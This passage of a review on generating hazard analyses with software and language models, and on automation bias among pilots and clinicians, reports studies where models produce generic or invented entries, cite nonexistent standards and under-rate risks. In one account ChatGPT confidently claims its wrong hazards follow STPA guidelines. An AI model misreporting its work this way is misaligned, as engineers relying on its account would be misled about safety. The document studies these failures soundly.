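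Designers who see the failure logic beside their own work may notice errors that a separate safety team would miss. But sharing a model does not keep it up to date with the car. If the factory fits a different pump and nobody changes the model, the design and the safety analysis will match, but both will be wrong.

### An assumption about pilots

Wrong premises also occur in analyses written by hand. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, the sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air gave readings that were far too high. MCAS, a flight control function that relied on that one sensor, responded by repeatedly moving the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

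Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS during certification and rated it "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, explains that Boeing based this rating on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, would need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft models.

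Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that would make MCAS move it. On the accident flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews therefore had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first, while the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognise. The Indonesian investigation agency KNKT and the NTSB differ on whether the tests included the full movement that MCAS could command, but they agree that Boeing did not evaluate the combined effect of the warnings.

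According to KNKT, Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly within three seconds. On the first aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint. Boeing had also judged that a pilot could counter each activation with the control column alone. But several activations, each only partly corrected, could add up to more than the column could overcome. An analysis that considers only whether MCAS activates, and not how many times, would miss this.

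The assumption about pilots also affected how much analysis Boeing had to do. Certification requires an FMEA and a fault tree only for the two highest severity levels, so Boeing did not need them for unintended MCAS activation, which was rated "major". The rating also permitted a design with a single sensor. KNKT believes an FMEA could have identified the danger.

A generator might have helped here, because it makes fault trees easy enough to produce for less severe hazards as well. A tree for unintended activation would have shown the sensor as a cut set with one member. A tree for losing control of the aircraft would have been less useful. KNKT says that Boeing treated the crew as completely reliable. With that assumption in the model, losing control would require both a sensor fault and a pilot error, and the generator would delete the branch because the pilot error could never occur.

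KNKT also found that, during development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the stabiliser, but did not record the updated analysis in the stabiliser's safety assessment. The FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known about the changes.

### Variation between manual analyses

Skilled engineers can build an analysis on a wrong premise without help from software, as the 737 MAX shows, so defenders of generated analyses can fairly ask whether manual ones are any better. Joshi and colleagues say that different engineers often produce substantively different fault trees for the same system, and that they settle on a final version through review and discussion.

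Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared seven teams' risk analyses of the same ammonia storage facility. The teams worked from the same documents, could visit the site once, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on common assumptions. Their estimates of how often the same accident would occur still differed widely, as did their assessments of the consequences. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were the most serious, but ranking accidents without probabilities could lead to completely different conclusions.

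Some of the variation came from the analysts' choices, such as which failure database to use and where to draw the boundary of the study. Lauridsen and colleagues note that even people who use the same computer program can get significantly different results. They also cite an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

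This is good evidence against treating a manual analysis as the correct answer, and a rule-based generator removes some of the variation. But disagreement can help people find errors. The coordinators of the ammonia exercise broke the calculations into small parts to find out where and why the teams had diverged. Repeated runs of a rule-based generator don't produce such disagreements, so nobody would have a reason to look for the power supply.

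The ammonia exercise cannot show whether generated or manual analyses contain more errors, because it compared the teams' results only with one another, not with a known correct answer. All seven teams also relied on the same description of the plant, so they could all have missed a pipe that was absent from the drawings, unless somebody noticed it during the visit. Checks of generated output have the same weakness.

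## Hazard analyses written by language models

A language model trained on descriptions of many other brakes might list the shared power supply that the engineers left out of their own model of the brake. Researchers have been measuring the quality of such analyses since 2023, but most published figures come from language models that are now several generations old.

### From a description to a reviewed table

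The simplest way to generate a hazard analysis is to ask a chatbot to "list the hazards of this brake". Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, considers this unsuitable for safety engineering because the output is often inconsistently structured, hard to trace to the input and hard to review. Dedicated tools usually split the analysis into steps and use a separate prompt for each.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool of this kind for STPA. For the example brake, it would work like this:

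1. The engineer supplies a written description of the brake.
2. Separate prompts request the losses to prevent, the hazards and the control structure, meaning the controllers and the commands they give.
3. Ordinary program code creates four empty slots for every command, one for each way in which a command can be unsafe.
4. The model fills each slot with an unsafe command or a reason why that type does not apply. It then writes a safety constraint for each unsafe command.
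5. Eight automatic checks search the text for problems such as vague wording, missing links and references to unverified standards.
6. The engineer reads the result. If the checks found errors, the tool withholds the PDF and e-mail versions until the engineer corrects them or overrides the block with a written justification.

The slots prevent the model from skipping a type of unsafe command, but they do not help if the model left a controller out of the control structure in step 2. If the brake pump controller is missing, the program creates no slots for its commands, and the finished table still has an entry in every slot.

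Tools for other methods follow a similar pattern. Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* presents LASAR, a tool that helps engineers rate risks under ISO 26262. The model proposes values for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and examples. The engineer changes or approves the values, and the software copies them into the table. LASAR also does a first sorting of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, which the engineer is supposed to check.

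Liang and Sin (2026) used language models to draft about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*). An engineer who spent two minutes on each row would need almost seven hours to review them.

### Following the wrong method

An early test shows that an analysis can look convincing without following the method at all. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave the *STPA Handbook*, which Thomas had co-written, to the newest version of ChatGPT at the time and asked it for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first answer listed hazards such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is the same mistake as listing "brake failure" as a hazard.

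Thomas asked for another attempt that used the handbook's sentence structure and treated the satellite as the system. The new list included the onboard processing unit failing to execute commands correctly, which is again a component failure. The answer also stated confidently that the hazards followed the STPA guidelines.

Further corrections changed little beyond the words Thomas had objected to. Thomas had to point out each related mistake before it was fixed, and had to repeat some handbook rules later in the conversation. Parts of the output resembled phrases from old published examples, some of them outdated or wrong. After 22 prompts, two hours and 6,400 words, Thomas had two acceptable hazards, each a single sentence. The reference list, from earlier analyses by people, had three: the satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions, enters an unstable or unrecoverable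 orbit, or cannot collect or return its data.

Thomas estimates that someone new to STPA typically needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method, 10 to 20 minutes to apply it, and one to three rounds of review. These figures were not measured in a group doing the same task as ChatGPT. Thomas also deliberately used simple prompts, because others had proposed using ChatGPT that way, and did not try to improve them, so the test is weak evidence of what a carefully designed tool can do. The more lasting lesson is that most of the wrong hazards would probably have seemed reasonable to someone without STPA training.

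*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports similar problems from trials of ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and on FRAM, a method for studying how normal variations in a system's activities can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format. But neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers, although each step of STPA depends on the one before.

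Expert involvement and better prompts helped in some tests. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared the results with published analyses by human experts. They judged ChatGPT inadequate on its own, but found that repeated exchanges between experts and ChatGPT could give better results than experts working alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced more relevant entries but covered less, which is a problem because missing entries are the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

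Charalampidou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in ChatGPT on the same method. According to Siddique, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe commands it produced. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that each prompt in that study contained only one command, without the rest of the system.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a picture of the whole control structure for an aircraft wheel brake from the *STPA Handbook*, along with the losses, the hazards and some sample entries. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe commands it identified correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. The improvement on Charalampidou's result could be due to the newer model, the fuller prompt, more lenient judges or an easier system. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o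 may have been trained on the example.

### Generic and invented entries

Language models seem better at suggesting ideas than at giving advice about a particular product. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, used ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to analyse fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. They surveyed product safety professionals about the quality of the output. ChatGPT did relatively well at brainstorming failure modes and ways to reduce risk, but its guidance for designers, users and regulators was too generic, occasionally outlandish, and less informed than a specialist's.

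Collier and colleagues chose the products from a database of recalls, so many of the dangers were already well documented. They also used the name of each product type rather than a specific model, which makes generic answers more likely. The result therefore provides little evidence of how ChatGPT would handle an unusual design, where an engineer needs new ideas more.

A process plant is a harder case, because the model has to work from a particular arrangement of pipes and valves. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same plant diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. Only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even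 if 37 percent of those were valid, a reviewer would have to find about 13 valid scenarios among more than 20 invalid ones.

The suggested safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures. A brake analysis with the same bias would often recommend workshop inspections and rarely propose a second pressure sensor. Such advice is easy to generate and hard to dispute, but it can steer engineers away from changing the design.

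Some entries have no basis in the description. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a trial of HAZOP.AI, a tool that runs a HAZOP in separate steps with an independent check on accuracy. The developers greatly improved its results by adjusting the prompts over a week, but some invented content always remained, such as failure modes that were not credible and conclusions that the supplied information could not support. Tetteh and colleagues also count references to inapplicable or nonexistent safety standards among the familiar errors of such tools.

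Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, a British conference, used more elaborate prompts or more realistic material. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) combined multi-step prompts with worked examples to analyse a portable unit that produces drinking water. Experts on the system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) used descriptions of real systems to compare generated hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Seldon concludes that language models can support engineers but not replace them, and Fulford and colleagues also advise caution. Neither abstract names a model or gives a score, so these conclusions are hard to compare with the other results.

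*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak risk reduction measures. Twenty-six of the papers proposed or discussed ideas without fully implementing them, so counting papers overestimates how much testing has been done.

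### Reading diagrams and rating risks

An FMEA tool that starts from a diagram must identify the parts before it can list their failures. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested general-purpose language models on diagrams of several car systems, against reference answers validated by someone with more than 12 years of experience in the field. The models extracted signals and categorised components with 92 percent accuracy, and their scores for severity, likelihood and detection were 70 to 90 percent accurate. Poorly drawn diagrams made the output markedly worse, and the models could not reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure. The abstract does not name the models.

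These percentages make the analyses sound more reliable than they would be in use. Engineers often multiply the three scores in an FMEA row to decide which failures to deal with first. If each score is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right in only about half of the rows. An extraction error can do more damage than a wrong score, because a component the model misses gets no rows at all.

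*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) was a much larger test with newer models. It collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in the car industry and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of them. Every case concerned the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not. For each case, the model received three worked examples and a driving situation with details such as the road, weather, speeds and distances. It then had to describe the hazardous event and rate its severity, exposure and controllability.

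ISO 26262 uses a lookup table to convert these three ratings into a risk grade. The lowest result, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, while grades A to D carry increasingly strict safety requirements. Certified safety engineers produced the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case. They agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

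The models were much less reliable. Wu and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which gives every grade equal weight, however rare it is, and equals 1 when every answer is right. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.261, and gave the correct grade in 41.5 percent of cases. One of the Qwen3.5 models was correct in 53.3 percent of cases but had a slightly lower macro-F1. A model can raise its accuracy by often giving a common grade, even if it rarely identifies the others.

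The most dangerous errors are those that rate a safety risk as QM, because an engineer who accepted that rating would treat the risk as an ordinary quality matter. Across the nine models, this happened in 14.9 percent of the cases that engineers had graded A, B or C. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share to 41.0 percent. For grade C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. Written reasoning may still make a reviewer trust the answer more.

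Some mistakes made the rating too strict. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down at 40 km/h. The engineers thought most drivers could avoid a collision and gave the situation grade B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure, but rated the situation as very hard to control, which raised the grade to D. The manufacturer would then have to meet the strictest requirements unnecessarily.

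Wu and colleagues also wrote a few fixed rules that used no language model. One rule assigned the highest severity if the other person was a pedestrian or cyclist, or if the two vehicles' speeds differed by at least 30 km/h. They had tested each language model with two kinds of prompt, for 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rules did better than 12 of these combinations on severity and 13 on controllability, but only five on the final grade. The best model beat the rules on every measure, though its lead on severity was small (0.514 to 0.444). The models tested were available by mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

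Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate risks badly. Their figures support only part of the first claim. When given only the worked examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but the best score for matching the chain of events in the engineers' description was 0.200. The models often left out important context, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

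The reference answers may be partly to blame. In one printed example, the engineers describe the car travelling downhill and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version has a straight road and no distance. The situation given to the model included the distance, so omitting it was a real error. But the situation as printed does not mention a slope, so no model could have inferred it.

### Different results on repeated runs

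Most of these tests report a single score for each model, which hides any variation between runs. Researchers can reduce the variation by lowering a model's randomness setting, as Wu and colleagues did where the models allowed it, but engineers who use an ordinary chatbot often cannot change this setting.

Tetteh and colleagues came across the problem in their own research. In an early trial, adding safety principles to the instructions seemed to raise the tool's coverage of a checklist to 100 percent, but the gain disappeared when they repeated the trial with fixed settings.

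Measuring the variation is also difficult. Two analyses can describe the same hazard in different words, so they can look mostly different or mostly alike depending on how they are compared. The first version of the tool compared entries by their labels and reported complete disagreement when two models had only used different names for the same controller. A later version counted shared words. For losses, hazards, unsafe commands and constraints, a comparison based on meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches than that version did.

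### What the scores measure

In the HAZOP study by Lee and colleagues, all four models scored above 86 percent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet at most 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. A high similarity score can be misleading because a wrong scenario can use almost the same words as a correct one. For example, "Channel A leaks, so the car needs a longer distance to stop" is correct, but replacing "longer" with "shorter" makes it wrong.

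Even a perfect measure of meaning would show only how well a generated analysis agrees with the reference list. Suppose the brake has 20 hazards and the experts listed 15 of them. A model that finds 12 of the 15 and none of the other five will score 80 percent, although it has found only 60 percent of the hazards. A second model that finds the same 12 and three that the experts missed will also score 80 percent for coverage, and a scoring program might count the three extra hazards as errors.

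Raeisdanaei and colleagues saw a small example of this in another task, where they had the model decide which hazards in the *STPA Handbook* could lead to which losses. For a radiation therapy system, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook and so counted as wrong. But at least one of these was clearly right. It connected the radiation exposure of someone other than the patient with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

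Having people judge each entry avoids this problem, but the result depends on what they count as useful. In the same study, the judges marked 49 of 50 generated accident scenarios for the aircraft brake (98 percent) as correct and useful. However, the prompt had included hazards from unrelated examples in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios were linked to these. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario need not involve a particular unsafe command. But the satellite scenario has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes, so the 98 percent figure is not good evidence of the analysis's quality.

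Judging entries one at a time also cannot show what the analysis leaves out. An analysis of the example brake could contain 50 correct and useful entries and still omit the shared power supply. The SAFARI test has a similar limit, because every case supplies the malfunction. It measures how well a model describes and rates unintended drive force, but not whether the model would have identified it.

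Siddique argues that before a system is in use, nobody can verify that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Some failures become apparent only through incidents, often years later. This is equally true of analyses written by people, so it is not a reason to prefer them. However, it means that scoring generated analyses against an expert's list cannot show whether they miss more of the hazards that matter than those written by people.

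A more informative test would be to give a model the original description of a system that later had an accident, then check whether the model's analysis includes the cause. Famous accidents would be poor test cases because the training data probably includes accounts of them. Gangopadhyay and colleagues raise the same concern about the public examples that many studies use, and recommend private or newly written ones. Suitable cases are scarce. Liang and Sin could not compare their worksheets directly with industrial ones because so few are available, and Siddique notes that companies usually keep their incident databases private to avoid liability and protect intellectual property.

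## Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Noticing a gap in a generated analysis depends largely on the engineer who reads it. Much of the research on how people check machines was done in cockpits and hospitals. Psychologists use several easily confused terms for trusting a machine too much.

Automation bias occurs when a machine's output replaces a person's own search for evidence. In one case, in Iraq in 2003, operators of Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified the friendly aircraft as threats, killing three people. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about nuclear regulation, cites a later analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classification, as well as training that put too little emphasis on verifying it.

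Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Suppose a mechanic has to compare an electronic brake tester with a reference gauge every morning, but after 200 mornings without a discrepancy starts checking only once a month. This can be complacent even if the tester never goes wrong, because the term refers to the rate of checking.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one is shown, whether or not it comes from a machine. In a classic experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates, although the number had nothing to do with the question.

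An experiment with radiologists fits all three terms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

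| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied the suggestion without studying the image showed automation bias. Another may have shown complacency by studying the first ten images closely and then checking too few of the rest. A third may have shown anchoring by studying every image but moving only one step away from a badly wrong suggestion. The scores do not show which of these happened. Recording how long each radiologist looked at an image would help, as would adding a second group who believed that the suggestions came from a colleague. The distinction matters because telling radiologists to look more carefully does little for those who already study every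 image.

### When relying on a machine is reasonable

An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver overlooks a soft tyre because the warning lamp is off. If the lamp comes on and the driver pumps up the tyre despite reading a normal pressure on a hand gauge, the driver makes a commission error, which is following wrong machine advice when contrary evidence is available.

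Relying on a good machine is not a bias in itself. Nobody recalculates every sum from a pocket calculator, and nobody should. What matters is whether the amount of checking suits the machine's reliability and the cost of an error. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal it, L the cost of an error that nobody notices and c the cost of the check. Suppose the brake tester is wrong for one car in a thousand, a second measurement reveals nine errors out of ten, and the measurement costs €5. If an unnoticed error costs €10,000 on average, each check saves €9 and the mechanic should make it. If an unnoticed error costs only €1,000, the check saves 90 cents and the mechanic can reasonably skip it. The same habit is complacent in the first case and sensible in the second.

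People seldom know p, and they have few chances to learn it when the machine is nearly always right. A more accurate machine can also fail to make the whole system safer. If a machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the user catches four out of five errors, 2 percent of the final results are wrong. If a better machine is wrong in only 2 percent of cases but the user stops checking, the final error rate is still 2 percent. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of harm from AI medical advice, warns of this effect.

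People can also miss a machine's benefits by trusting it too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians' median scores were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who had access to it gained very little.

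### Students and pilots with a fallible warning system

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the best-known experiment on omission and commission errors, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving circle while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

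Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors.

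The aid still improved the total score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. A mistake on one of those 12 events would have to be nearly twice as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88 for the aid to do more harm than good. That could well be true in a real cockpit if a warning system fails mainly in unusual situations.

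The students with the aid checked less, but they followed the circle no better than the others and found the session just as difficult. If they were saving their attention for other work, it brought no measurable benefit, so "bias" is a fair description. However, they were taking part for course credit, and nobody's life depended on their responses.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots made the same two types of error in a flight simulator. One scenario involved a false alert about an engine. Stein reports that some pilots shut down the engine in the simulator after saying beforehand that they would not do so because of such an alert. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Asking people afterwards how they reached a decision is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked.

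### Why people miss the contrary evidence

A pilot who follows a false engine alert may never have looked at the engine gauges, or may have looked but trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

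On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, they nearly always followed it, and when both were equally reliable, their choices split about evenly. Skitka concludes that the people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, because students who could see both readings used them sensibly.

According to Siddique's summary, Parasuraman and Manzey gave a broader explanation in 2010, tracing both complacency and automation bias to the way attention works rather than to mere carelessness. A person can watch only a few things closely. When a machine has handled one of them reliably for a long time, it makes sense to give more attention to the others, and most of the time nothing bad happens. The account predicts that people will miss more of a machine's errors when they have other tasks to do, and that telling them to be careful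 will have little effect.

However, Skitka's scenario does not rule out the other explanation, because both readings were equally prominent, participants were told how reliable they were, and checking took no extra effort. A pilot in a busy cockpit has to look for the reading, and may then discount it or look straight at it without taking it in.

### Wrong advice from AI

Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI advice affected the diagnoses that clinicians in 13 US states made from short written descriptions of patients. Stein reports that accurate advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. If these averages held when clinicians received both kinds of advice, the advice would lower overall accuracy once more than about 20 to 28 percent of it was biased. Many tools probably give biased advice less often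 than that, but a systematic error repeatedly affects the same kind of patient, who doesn't benefit from the tool's accuracy with others.

Other medical studies that Stein cites found smaller effects. Trainee doctors who interpreted heart recordings with deliberately inaccurate advice were right 48 percent of the time, down from 57 percent. Across several studies of decision aids, clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases after seeing the machine's advice.

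The problem also occurs outside medicine. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which access to AI lowered performance by 19 points on tasks that the AI didn't handle well. Siddique calls this direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether the AI helps. But the figure compares consultants with and without AI on one kind of task, so it is better evidence about the fit between tool and task than about different ways of working. It also doesn't show whether the consultants accepted the AI's answer unread or started from it and adjusted too little.

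Recent trials with language models have had mixed results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

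*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 percent for physicians who received unaltered ChatGPT advice and 73.3 percent for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, and a physician who recognised and ignored the bad advice could still score lower than one who received good advice. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The trial also cannot show whether the training course was useful, because every physician had taken it.

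*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the language model. It compared notes from specialists whose patients had used the chatbot before the consultation with notes from specialists whose patients had not. A program could tell the two sets apart little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

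That result is reassuring, but the comparison is a weak test of automation bias. If the chatbot mostly suggested what the specialists would have written anyway, the notes would not show whether they had copied it. The comparison also did not test how the specialists responded to a planted error. Trials outside the laboratory are rare, though. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks.

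### Expertise, workload and accountability

Experience reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell by almost half. Experts probably do better because they form their own judgement quickly enough to notice when they disagree with the suggestion. Stein also reports from systematic reviews that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both omission and commission errors.

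According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Experts may therefore lose much of their usual advantage when they face an unfamiliar type of problem.

Workload is central to the attention account, but the experiments above do not test its role well. Skitka's students all had to follow the circle while watching for events, so the main experiment had no group that only monitored. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and still did worse with flawed advice, which suggests that extreme time pressure is not necessary. Stein argues that slow, careful work removes some of the pressure but allows other problems to develop over months, as people get used to a reliable tool and lose practice at doing the work themselves. This is plausible,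 but experiments lasting an hour or two cannot confirm it.

Requiring pilots to account for their performance had no significant effect in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Stein describes this kind of finding as evidence that internalised accountability reduces errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found the pattern in an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. It is also much less clear how an employer could create a feeling of accountability than how it could require a signature.

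### Teams, warnings and practice with failures

Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared individual students with pairs in the same flight simulation and found that the pairs made just as many errors of both types. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and each student or pair missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, or about 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 percent of the time.

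Both members of a pair depended on the same aid, and each could assume that the other was watching the gauges. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems during the flight, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The result is evidence against adding a second person to the same arrangement, but two people with separate sources of information and more time might do better.

Skitka and colleagues also told some students that they must verify all of the aid's output, and showed half of all the students the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Students who received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce the number of silent events they missed.

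This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a trained person a specific claim to check. When the system fails to flag a problem, nothing prompts a check, so the person can catch the problem only by continuing to watch everything.

Experiencing automation failures seems to reduce automation bias more than being warned that they are possible. According to Stein, aviation training reduces the bias most when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures, though it does not remove it. The radiologists, by contrast, saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Deliberate failures probably also give people a better idea of p, the chance that the machine is wrong, but they have to occur often enough for people to remember them and resemble the machine's real errors.

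Another approach is to warn people which answers are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

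The paper calls this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave the physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong. The value of that information depends on the other three models not making the same mistake. The researchers inserted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them, but they might well share an error that ChatGPT made on its own.

### When explanations help

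In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explaining the machine's answers did little to help clinicians catch its errors. Stein reports that biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points from their unaided level without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, got a better result. They gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who either worked alone or received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points. A diagnosis without an explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

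When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave that same wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 percent for the other two kinds of advice. The list seemed to make them settle on a diagnosis too early, which doctors use such lists to avoid. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others.

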